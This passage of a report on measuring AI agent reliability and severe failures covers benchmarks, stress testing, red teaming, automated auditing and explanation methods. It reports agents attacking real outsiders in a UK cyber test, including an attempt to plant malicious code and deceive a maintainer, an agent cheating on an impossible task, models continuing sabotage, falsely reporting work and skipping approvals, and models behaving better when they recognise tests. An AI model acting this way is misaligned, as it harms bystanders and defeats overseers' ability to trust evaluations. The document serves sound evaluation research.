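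The twelve metrics fall into four groups. The scores run from 0 to 1 and come from the project's website, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

| Group | What the metrics measure | Range across 15 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, types of action, order of actions and cost | 0.69–0.84 |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy holds up when tools fail, formats change or instructions are reworded | 0.84–0.99 |
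| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its accuracy, separates successes from failures, and does both together | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how severe the violations are | 0.77–1.00 |

Accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%, and overall reliability, the average of the first three groups, ranged from 0.69 to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy had risen steadily. Models coped well with failing tools but often did worse after a harmless change of wording. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

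Outcome consistency is the square of the difference between an agent's share of successes and its share of failures on each task. An agent that succeeds five times out of five scores 1, four out of five gives 0.36, and three out of five gives 0.04. An agent that always fails also scores 1. The least accurate agent, which solved only 16.7% of tasks, therefore has a higher outcome consistency than ten of the other fourteen, so a high reliability score does not prove that an agent works. This scoring is deliberate, because a company can plan around failures that always occur on the same tasks.

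Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall average and would treat any decline in it as a hard constraint. This is sensible, but the safety score still leaves out a good deal. One agent is shown with a score of 1.00 although it broke a rule on about 1% of tasks, because most of its violations were minor and the website rounds to two decimal places.

The larger problem, as with Models A and B, is the cap on severity. If two agents each commit a high-severity violation on 1% of tasks, both score 0.99, even if one loses $50 each time and the other $50 million. Weighting the larger loss in proportion, at 1 million instead of 1, would lower the second agent's score to −9,999. Such differences matter a great deal if *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) is right that the severity of agents' failures is commonly heavy-tailed. An assessor should therefore keep the number of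 violations at each severity level and attach the actual losses.

The study also illustrates the doubts about test equipment that Littlewood and Strigini raised in 2011. In an earlier version, agents working on GAIA could open a file containing the correct answers, recognise the benchmark from folder names, or find copies of the answers online. The Princeton researchers closed these loopholes and corrected the formula for outcome consistency before publishing the final version. A larger test with the same loopholes would have made the scores more precise without making them more accurate.

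### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Kelly and colleagues at Google tested whether the best models can answer easy questions every time. A typical question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many have no steam rising from them. Their benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. Eighteen models answered every question six times.

Their strictest measure is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it tries each of the four questions in a family four times. If a model answered a question correctly c times out of six, the chance that four of those six answers, drawn at random, are all correct is

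C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from c. Five correct answers out of six give an ordinary accuracy of 83%, but a chance of only 5/15, or 33%, that all four are correct. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the score for the family.

The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% on the strict measure, which required every answer to be right. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the strict measure.

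These results help to separate random failures from failures that particular inputs trigger. GPT-6.2 Astra had a single-try accuracy of 97.8%. If its errors had been random, it would have got all 16 answers right about 70% of the time (0.978 to the power of 16). It did so 92.4% of the time, because its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

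Different models also tended to fail on the same questions. In one family of four questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, which accounted for 78 failed answers, compared with 11 for the other three combined. This is a problem for a company that wants to use a second model to check the first, since both may fail on the same request.

The failure rates do not apply to ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so the benchmark is harder for models than a random sample of easy questions would be. People also made mistakes, with individual human testers answering 90.8% of the original questions in the final set correctly. The benchmark also does not measure severity. About 40% of the failures the researchers examined were near misses, such as a count that was off by one. That error is harmless when counting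 mugs but could be serious when counting tablets in a prescription.

### From one in a hundred to one in a million

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) graded the severity of failures. It gave models tasks from 44 occupations and asked experts to compare the results with work by human professionals. Graders then reviewed a sample of the comparisons GPT-5 had lost and rated about 3% of them as catastrophic, a category that includes a wrong diagnosis and advice to commit fraud.

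The share of failures that are catastrophic is different from the rate of catastrophic failures. If a model failed on one task in 100 and 3% of those failures were catastrophic, it would fail catastrophically on three tasks in 10,000. A company handling 10 million requests a year would then have 3,000 catastrophic failures. The share could also rise as models improve. If a developer removed half of the ordinary failures and none of the catastrophic ones, the share would almost double, but the system would be no more dangerous.

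The larger of these tests can usually detect a failure that occurs about once in 100 tasks, but the 26 tasks from τ-bench would miss it about 77% of the time. Even if a model made no errors, the 3/n bound shows that any of these tests could reveal little about much rarer failures.

| Benchmark | Different tasks | Failure rate that a perfect score would not rule out |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, verified tasks | 26 | 11% |
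| GAIA | 165 | 1.8% |
| *Humanity's First Exam* | 544 | 0.6% |

Repeating the same tasks helps detect only random failures. To rule out a failure rate above one in a million, a benchmark would need 3 million different tasks, more than 5,000 times as many as *Humanity's First Exam*.

An assessor also cannot simply extrapolate from common failures to rare ones, because they may have different causes. Model B might make its $10 errors by misreading invoices and its $50 million error by confusing two batches of payments. Reading invoices more accurately would then raise its score without reducing the risk of the $50 million error. The company would have to test about 30 million ordinary requests to have a 95% chance of seeing that error at least once.

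## Searching for severe failures with stress tests and red teams

The company could find that error with far fewer tests if it looked for the conditions that cause it. Suppose Model B confuses two batches only when the bank's confirmation of the previous batch fails to arrive, which happens on one request in 1,000, and the agent's list of account numbers is out of date, which happens on one in 10,000. If these faults are independent, they coincide on one request in 10 million, but a tester who causes both on purpose will see the error straight away.

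The tester doesn't know in advance which pair of faults causes the failure, but can try them all. If there are 50 possible faults, testing each one alone and every pair takes 50 plus 1,225 tests, or 1,275 in total. At one cent per test, this search costs about $13, compared with $300,000 for 30 million ordinary requests.

Searching for failures does not measure how often they occur in real use. One failure in 1,275 tests does not mean that the agent fails once in 1,275 requests, because the tester chose conditions that hardly ever occur. A search that finds no failures doesn't support the 3/n bound either, because the tests are not a random sample of real requests. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, a search helps to answer what can go wrong, but not how likely it is.

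### Listing hazards and building scenarios

Hazard analysis needs no tests. Analysts draw a diagram of the system, including the people in it, and list the actions that could cause harm. One common method, system-theoretic process analysis, considers four ways each action can be unsafe. For example, an agent that releases batches might fail to release one that is due, release one that it should not, release one at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop too early or too late. The analysts then work backwards to possible causes, such as a missing confirmation. The weakness of this approach is that they can only analyse actions they have thought of.

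A scenario stress test turns an entry on that list into a case the system has to handle. The tester writes a severe but plausible situation, defines in advance what counts as a failure, and runs the system several times with varied details. Banks do something similar when they estimate their losses in a hypothetical recession.

The system has to act in the scenario, not just answer questions about it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, criticise tests that describe a dilemma in a few sentences and ask a language model what it would do. An agent in real use has to pick out the relevant facts from a stream of emails, files and messages, and can take many more actions than a questionnaire offers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary, but an experiment described below supports their criticism.

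### Injecting faults

The missing confirmation and the outdated list are examples of fault injection. This method requires a list of faults and a copy of the system that testers can safely break. Rabanser and colleagues used it when they made agents' tools fail, but their robustness score reflects only accuracy. A tester looking for severe failures also has to check what the agent did when it could not finish the task.

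The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, once misconfigured a cybersecurity task so that it was impossible to solve. AISI reports that the model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's own test systems. A completion score would have recorded this as an ordinary failure. Misconfigured instructions also contributed to a more serious incident in July 2026.

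Trying every combination soon becomes impractical. Fifty faults can form 19,600 combinations of three, and each fault can occur at different points in a long task. Adaptive stress testing, which engineers developed for aircraft collision-avoidance software, uses a learning program to choose the disturbances in a simulation. The program looks for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. If p(x_t) is the probability of the disturbance at step t, given everything that has happened so far, it maximises

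log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(x_T), provided that the run ends in failure

Model B's pair of faults scores log(1/1,000) + log(1/10,000), or about −16.1. Three independent faults, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, would score −20.7, so the program would rank the pair higher.

Most runs end safely. To help the program learn from these runs too, the tester subtracts from their scores a penalty that grows with the distance from failure. For the payments company, which counts a loss above $10 million as a catastrophe, the penalty could be the gap between $10 million and the largest wrong payment in the run. The penalty only helps if failures build up gradually. If wrong payments jump from ten dollars to $50 million, no run comes close to failure beforehand, and the penalty gives the program little guidance.

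The result is the most likely route to failure that the program has found. The total failure rate may be higher than the probability of that route because other routes may exist. The method also depends on the simulator and on the assumed probabilities, which are easier to estimate for a lost message than for an oddly worded request.

### Human and automated testers

In human red teaming, people try to make the system fail. The organiser gives them access, a list of forbidden outcomes and a fixed number of hours. Experts can notice something odd and follow it up, which isn't possible with a fixed set of scenarios. But the number of failures they find depends on their skill and patience as well as on the system, and people tend to try what has worked before. They may also test one agent at a time and miss failures that arise when agents interact. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI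 Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists red teaming of several agents together among its research priorities.

Automated auditing uses AI models to test other models. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in Petri, a widely used open-source tool. A person writes a short "seed" instruction describing the kind of behaviour to look for. An auditor model then invents a situation, plays the users and writes the results of any tools the tested model calls. After a set number of turns, 30 in this study, a judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on qualities such as how concerning the behaviour was.

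The judge needs testing as well. Ahlqvist and colleagues compared judges with human labels on 65 transcripts, and a judge that scored one quality at a time matched them more closely than one that scored everything at once. The auditor and judge may also miss the same things as the model they test, just as the models in *Humanity's First Exam* tended to fail on the same questions.

| Method | What the tester needs | When to stop | Main cost |
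|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | A diagram of the system and people who know it | After asking every question about every action | Staff time |
| Scenario stress test | Severe, plausible cases with a definition of failure | After the planned number of runs | Writing cases and judging results |
| Fault injection | A list of faults and a safe copy of the system | After trying every fault and chosen combination | Building the copy |
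| Adaptive stress testing | A simulator, probabilities and a measure of distance from failure | When the budget runs out or the results stop improving | The simulator and many runs |
| Human red teaming | Access, expertise and clear rules | When the agreed hours run out | Experts' time |
| Automated auditing | Seed instructions, an auditor and a judge | After a fixed number of turns per seed | Computing and checks on the judge |

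Models can also search the records of past runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests that found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A fourth incident later turned up in transcripts the scan had left out, so a better judge model would not have caught it. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple filter for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

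### The UK cyber test of July 2026

AISI ran its July 2026 test to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing hacking skills, and not to search for misbehaviour, according to its *Incident Report*. Seven models made 122 attempts at a challenge that involved finding a protected piece of data. AISI let the agents use the internet, mainly to download tools, and switched off the developers' cybersecurity safeguards to see the most the models could do.

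In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations unconnected to the test. Nine of these were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms, and the other was a run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and deceive its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

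A capability test had revealed how one of the models would behave. AISI had considered the risk of internet access and judged it acceptable for earlier models, but had not foreseen that an agent would use that access to target strangers. A hazard analysis that listed only "download tools" would also have missed this.

Nine runs out of 43 is 21%. The data would be compatible with a rate from about 10% to 36% if the runs were independent, but they were not, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used. The conditions were also far from normal use, because the safeguards were off and the task was very hard. In some runs, the prompt wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, since agents sometimes acted the same way when they had the instructions they needed.

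### What the replays showed

Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that the people it targeted were simulated. The simplest explanation would be that the model was honestly mistaken. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* by replaying the incident in a simulation. In long tasks, software periodically replaces the transcript with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the most serious action and added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, running 25 replays at each of nine levels of clarification. In separate runs, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

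With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16 clarifications, it still continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued the attack in three of 25.

A lack of information therefore cannot be the whole cause. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for saying no. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers also have such files. The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of invalid reason, all supporting the conclusion that let the model carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded the model for completing tasks even when it reasoned badly. Their evidence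 for this explanation is indirect because they had no details of the training.

The replays also support Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's warning. Järviniemi and colleagues found the same gap in GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and three other Claude models (Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5). These models often continued the attack even though they said, when asked, that it would harm real people, so they would have passed a questionnaire.

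Järviniemi and colleagues then ran a broader stress test of 100 automatically generated, simulated cybersecurity scenarios. Using Petri, they ran each scenario two to five times per model and counted how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason given for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
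| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because 153 of its 200 runs reached the model's text limit before the planned end. The figures for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 were both zero, but the models gave different reasons for stopping. Opus 5.5 mostly cited the limits of the task or the possible harm. GPT-5.5 mostly cited obstacles, so it might attack if given an easier opportunity, and a more capable successor might also attack.

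The two experiments looked for the same known failure and gave very different results for some models. GPT-5.5 attempted no attack in 500 runs of the broad test, and Opus 5 attempted one in only 1%, yet both often continued the attack in the replays, which began with it already under way. AISI found a similar pattern when it tested whether models would sabotage safety research. No model did so unprompted, but when a run started with sabotage already in progress, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4% and Opus 4.6 3%. Opus 4.7 never did. A stress test that always starts before anything has gone wrong will miss failures of this kind. Some tests of the payments agent should therefore begin with a wrong payment half complete.

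Tests that search for severe failures can also cause them. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. It resumed most testing only after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reviewing how it designs tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, complicates all of these results because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed this awareness and decreased when they added it, which suggests that awareness directly affects behaviour.

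Researchers measure evaluation awareness in two main ways. They can count how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. This gives a lower bound because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* warns that such counts may be unreliable, and Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at concealing their awareness. Researchers can also show a model transcripts and ask which ones come from tests. Ahlqvist and colleagues consider this closer to an upper bound.

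*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) took the second approach with 12 models and 746 transcripts. It measured how well each model ranked tests above real use, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three big developers scored highest in its family.

The figures for recent models vary widely. In the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but identified one 45% of the time when asked afterwards. GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of runs, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

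The effect on a clean result can be large. Suppose a model recognises a share a of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the remaining (1 − a) × n tests say anything about its behaviour in real use, so the 3/n bound becomes

3 / ((1 − a) × n)

After 300 clean and otherwise representative tests, the bound would normally be 1%. If the model recognised 96% of them, only 12 informative tests would remain, and the exact bound would be 22%. This is a worst case, since a model that considers whether it is being tested may not conclude that it is, and may behave the same either way. But if it recognises every test, more clean results will not lower the bound.

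The problem has already affected real assessments. Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often in the 100 scenarios but recognised the test much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement is real. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model too often voiced suspicion that it was being tested.

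A model that thinks it is in a simulation can also look worse than it is, because it may do things there that it would not do in reality. This could explain some of GPT-6 Astra's attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating bad behaviour in an apparent simulation as important evidence, because Mythos 5 attacked real people while calling them simulated, which weakened the case for treating it leniently. OpenAI has also found signs of simulation awareness in 0.76% of its models' internal traffic, even though that traffic was real work.

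### Making tests more realistic

One approach is to make tests harder to recognise. Testers can replay real conversations, inspect a model's internals for signs of test awareness, and make the simulation more realistic. Ahlqvist and colleagues had the auditor draft four versions of each action. A copy of the tested model criticised each draft, the auditor revised it twice, and the copy chose the version that looked most like real use. To measure realism, they showed the tested model pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. If it could not distinguish them, it would choose the audit half the time.

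| Tested model | Audit chosen as more realistic, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The improvement still leaves all four models well below 50%. In coding tasks, running the tested model inside the software that programmers use also helped, raising the figure for Sonnet 4.6 from 9% to 21%, and combining the two methods worked better than either alone.

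On a fixed budget, making audits more realistic leaves less room for search. For about the same cost as a refined audit of 30 turns, the auditor could have 235 turns and try many different approaches. The worst behaviour this produced was more concerning, but the transcripts were less realistic. Ahlqvist and colleagues prefer the wider search for finding as much misbehaviour as possible in current models, which they think rarely game their tests, and the realistic audits where gaming is a concern. Realism is more useful for interpreting a clean result, but an assessor who is still compiling a list of failure modes should probably search widely first.

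More realistic audits also changed which failures appeared. GPT-5.5's scores became less concerning, partly because the realistic audits never produced the circumstances that had led it to take drastic actions, such as emailing a regulator, in the cruder ones. Opus 4.8, however, more often reported work it had not done and skipped approval steps that its instructions required. This is a good reason for the payments company to keep its plan to enforce the $1 million approval rule in separate software, and not only in the agent's instructions.

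## Using explanations of predictions to find severe errors

When a stress test or a customer complaint reveals a severe failure, explanation methods can help the company find the cause, so that it can repair the fault and look for others like it. Many of these methods need only a model's inputs and outputs, so a company can use them on a model it has bought from someone else. The evidence that explanations can also expose faults nobody has noticed yet is much weaker.

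### A fault in 10 of a million invoices

Suppose the payments company has another model, which uses 12 facts about an invoice to estimate how many dollars the company owes a merchant. If the invoice has no currency code and the merchant is abroad, the model treats the foreign amount as dollars, which adds $1 million to the estimate. Neither fact otherwise affects the estimate. One invoice in 1,000 has no currency code, and one in 100 comes from abroad. If these are independent, the fault affects 10 of every million invoices.

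Feature attribution divides a model's output among its inputs to show which ones mattered. A widely used version, SHAP, comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It relies on the Shapley value, which game theorists use to share out a team's winnings according to what each player adds. The value for input i is

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

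F is the set of all inputs, and the sum runs over every group S that leaves out input i. The term v(S) is the model's average output when the analyst knows only the inputs in S. The formula averages how much learning input i changes v, across every order in which the analyst could learn the inputs.

To estimate v(S) for a failing invoice, the analyst keeps the inputs in S, fills in the others from ordinary invoices, runs the model many times and averages the results. Before the analyst knows anything about the invoice, the fault adds an average of $10 to the estimate. Knowing only that the code is missing raises this to $10,000, because one merchant in 100 is abroad. Knowing only that the merchant is abroad raises it to $1,000. With both facts, it is $1 million. The SHAP value of the missing code is therefore

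½ × ($10,000 − $10) + ½ × ($1,000,000 − $1,000) = $504,495

The same calculation gives the values for the other kinds of invoice.

| Type of invoice | Number per million | SHAP value of currency code | SHAP value of merchant's location |
|---|---|---|---|
| No code, merchant abroad | 10 | $504,495 | $495,495 |
| No code, domestic merchant | 990 | $4,995 | −$5,005 |
| Code, merchant abroad | 9,990 | −$505 | $495 |
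| Code, domestic merchant | 989,010 | −$5 | −$5 |
| Average size, ignoring signs | | $19.98 | $19.80 |

An analyst who has one of the ten failing invoices can see which two inputs to check. But a chart of global importance usually shows only the averages in the last row. If the other ten inputs have average effects of $50 to $2,000, the two that cause the $1 million error rank last on the chart.

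Repeating the analysis may not correct this impression. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared SHAP rankings across models of credit card default and found that the strongest and weakest inputs kept similar ranks, while the ranks of those in the middle varied more. The evidence comes from one dataset and one type of model. If the pattern holds here, the currency code would rank near the bottom every time, and an analyst might mistake that consistency for proof that it is harmless.

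A better chart for tail risk would average only over the 100 invoices with the largest errors. The two inputs would then each score about $50,000 and rank first. *Explaining Risks* (2025) generalizes this idea, using Shapley values to divide up a model's risk instead of its average prediction. The simple chart requires the analyst to know the correct amounts, since the largest errors can't be identified without them.

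SHAP values also depend on the cases the analyst uses for comparison. If the analyst compares a failing invoice only with others that have no currency code, the missing code gets a value of zero and the merchant's location gets $990,000. Both sets of values are correct for the comparison cases used. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the mathematical result establishing the uniqueness of Shapley values does not specify which comparison cases to use.

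Exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Twelve inputs form 4,096 groups, but 50 form more than a quadrillion, so analysts usually estimate the values from a sample of groups.

### Variants, counterfactuals and simpler models

LIME, another common attribution method, fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one case. The analyst creates many variants of the case, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to variants that resemble the original. The analyst then fits a formula g, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, by minimising

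Σ π(x′) × [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

Here f is the model, x′ is a variant, π is its weight, and Ω is a penalty for complicated formulas. The coefficients in the fitted formula are the explanation. Lundberg and Lee showed that this procedure produces Shapley values with a particular choice of π and Ω, which is how one popular version of SHAP works.

Like SHAP, LIME has to start from the right case. If an analyst creates 5,000 variants of an ordinary invoice by drawing each input at its usual frequency, there is only about a 5% chance that at least one has both no currency code and a foreign merchant. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) adds that LIME's results can vary between runs because the variants are random, and that they depend on how widely the analyst defines the neighbourhood of a case.

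Counterfactual explanations identify a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For a failing invoice, either adding the currency code or changing the merchant's location to domestic removes the whole $1 million error. This distinguishes the error from two separate faults of $500,000 each, which would have almost the same SHAP values. If the faults were separate, correcting one input would remove only half the error. With 12 inputs, the analyst can try changing each one individually in about 12 runs. The analyst still has to decide which change is a sensible repair, since the company can ask for a currency code but can't change where the merchant is located.

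A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates a complicated one. The company could fit all the model's estimates with a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. That tree could fail to reproduce the fault and still match the model's estimates on 99.999% of invoices.

A tree that predicts large errors is more useful. Trained on all million invoices and their correct amounts, it would first split on whether the currency code is missing, which narrows the search to 1,000 invoices. A second split on whether the merchant is abroad would then isolate all ten failures. A random sample of 10,000 invoices has only about a 10% chance of containing any failure. If it contains exactly one, almost anything unusual about that invoice will seem to explain the failure.

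The tree's settings also affect what it finds. Analysts often require a minimum number of cases in each group so that the tree does not fit chance patterns. If the minimum is 100, the tree has to stop after the first question, with a group in which 1% of invoices fail. That group is still a good lead for further tests. But no setting will help if the company has not yet received the kind of invoice that triggers the fault.

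### Grouping errors into slices

Decision trees need inputs with clear meanings, such as a country or a currency code. Images and free text lack such inputs, so researchers have developed slice discovery methods, which look for groups of similar cases on which a model does badly. In a well-known example, some models that detect collapsed lungs in X-rays learned to rely on chest drains, which doctors use to treat the condition, and missed patients who had not yet been treated.

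*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) introduced a three-step method. It first converts each case into a list of numbers, so that similar images and the text that describes them have similar numbers. It then looks for clusters of similar cases that have the same correct answer and the same prediction by the model. Finally, it compares each cluster with thousands of phrases and picks the closest as a description.

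In 1,235 test setups, each with at least one known weak group, *Domino* identified 36% of the groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For ordinary photographs, its top-ranked description was correct in 35% to 41% of setups, depending on the cause of the weakness. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give people a false sense of security about failures the tools have missed.

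That warning is especially relevant to tail risk. In the tests, a "rare" group made up between 1% and 10% of a class of images. The ten failing invoices make up 0.001% of cases, a thousand times rarer than the rarest of those groups. Some search methods exclude such groups by design. *CASPER* (2026), which uses slices to choose tests for software built on language models, describes an earlier tool that searches for frequent patterns, with a minimum-frequency setting. If an analyst set the minimum at 0.1% of cases, the search would discard the ten invoices even though the model fails on all of them.

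Newer work still uses a measure poorly suited to this problem. *GH-ESD* (2025) and *CB-SLICE* (2026) both report how many of the ten cases that best match a discovered group belong to a known weak group. A high score means the group is real, but it is little help in estimating how many severe failures lie outside every group, which is what a risk manager most needs to know.

### Experiments with hidden faults

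The first large test of whether explanations expose unknown faults had discouraging results. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) deliberately trained faulty image models. For one model, they added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, so the model learned to associate the tag with that age group. Other models relied on a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty only if adding the tag, stripes or blur to other images changed its prediction more than 85% of the time.

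They then compared maps of the pixels that mattered with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. On a scale where unrelated images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1, maps from four attribution methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 for the faulty model for hand X-rays. The maps still scored 0.46 to 0.61 for a sound model that did not rely on the tag, so they could raise a false alarm about a harmless tag. They also did not reliably reveal the blurred background, and on X-rays without the tag they gave little sign that the model was faulty.

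Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a model that identified dog breeds, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5. People who saw a faulty model without any explanation gave it a median rating of 4. Three types of explanation lowered this to 3, which is more cautious but not a rejection. Among people who had been told what fault to look for, only one group rejected the model, with a median of 2. That group used a method that measured how far the model depended on a concept the user had named in advance.

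*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes such a general conclusion, arguing that some explanation methods may detect unknown faults. Later successes suggest that detection depends heavily on whether the case being examined contains the trigger. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) describes a model that recognised emotions in speech but had learned to rely on coughs that the researchers had added. The explanations located the coughs with an average score of 0.92, where guessing would score 0.5. But every recording in that test contained a cough, so the analyst already had a triggering case. The explanations also gave the cough some importance in a model that had never learned to rely on it.

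Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trace an error to particular regions of particular training images. This exposed shortcuts that ordinary attribution had missed, which limits how far the earlier negative result applies. The method requires access to the training data, which the buyer of a commercial model rarely has.

The most realistic test of explanations is whether they can flag individual mistakes after a model moves to a new setting. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) found no earlier study that compared explanations with the model's own confidence for this purpose. It also cites a randomised study in which showing explanations to clinicians did not offset the harm from a biased model. Until there is better evidence, hospitals should not treat a plausible heatmap as a sign that a diagnosis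 is safe.

### Mathematical limits and deliberate deception

Some weaknesses of attribution would remain even with unlimited computing power. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, considered an analyst who uses attributions to decide whether a small change in an input would affect a model's output. They measured sensitivity, the chance of recognising a model that does react, and specificity, the chance of recognising one that does not. For SHAP and similar methods, and for models about as flexible as a neural network, they proved that in the worst case

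specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin works as well as using SHAP to infer how a model behaves near a given case. The proof constructs two models that behave differently near that case but have identical attributions. Such models can exist because SHAP attributions also depend on how a model behaves on the comparison cases, which may be very different from the case under study.

A worst-case proof may not apply to the models people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks on eight standard datasets. SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but none did well on images.

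Despite this result, SHAP is still useful for the failing invoice, because the analyst wants to know why one estimate is so much higher than the average, and SHAP divides that difference among the model's inputs. But it would be a mistake to use the same values to predict whether a slightly different invoice would also fail. For such questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on many altered cases. In one example with ten inputs, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect sensitivity to a small change more than 90% of the time, without false alarms, which would cost $200 at one cent per run.

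Amoukou and Brunel showed a related problem in 2026. Both SHAP and LIME can give credit to inputs that have no effect on the case at hand, even when the inputs are independent and the calculation is exact. In a mild example from the table of invoices, the fault adds nothing when a domestic invoice has no currency code, yet SHAP assigns about $5,000 to the missing code and about −$5,000 to the merchant's location. Amoukou and Brunel propose dividing cases into regions where the same inputs matter, then measuring importance within each region. This would suit the invoice model if the data contained enough failures to form a region.

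Someone can also manipulate explanations on purpose. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that based their decisions entirely on race or gender, but whose explanations mostly pointed to harmless inputs. This worked because both methods run a model on artificial cases that look different from real ones. SHAP was harder to fool than LIME, but both could be fooled. Later papers, such as *SHLIME* (2025), propose defences. A buyer judging a vendor's model should still test it on real cases with known answers rather than rely on the vendor's explanations alone.

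### Reasons that language models give

Language models can explain themselves in words, and many write out a "chain of thought" before they answer. An explanation is faithful only if it describes how the model actually reached its answer. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, note that unfaithful explanations commonly give reasons that played no part in the answer or leave out reasons that did.

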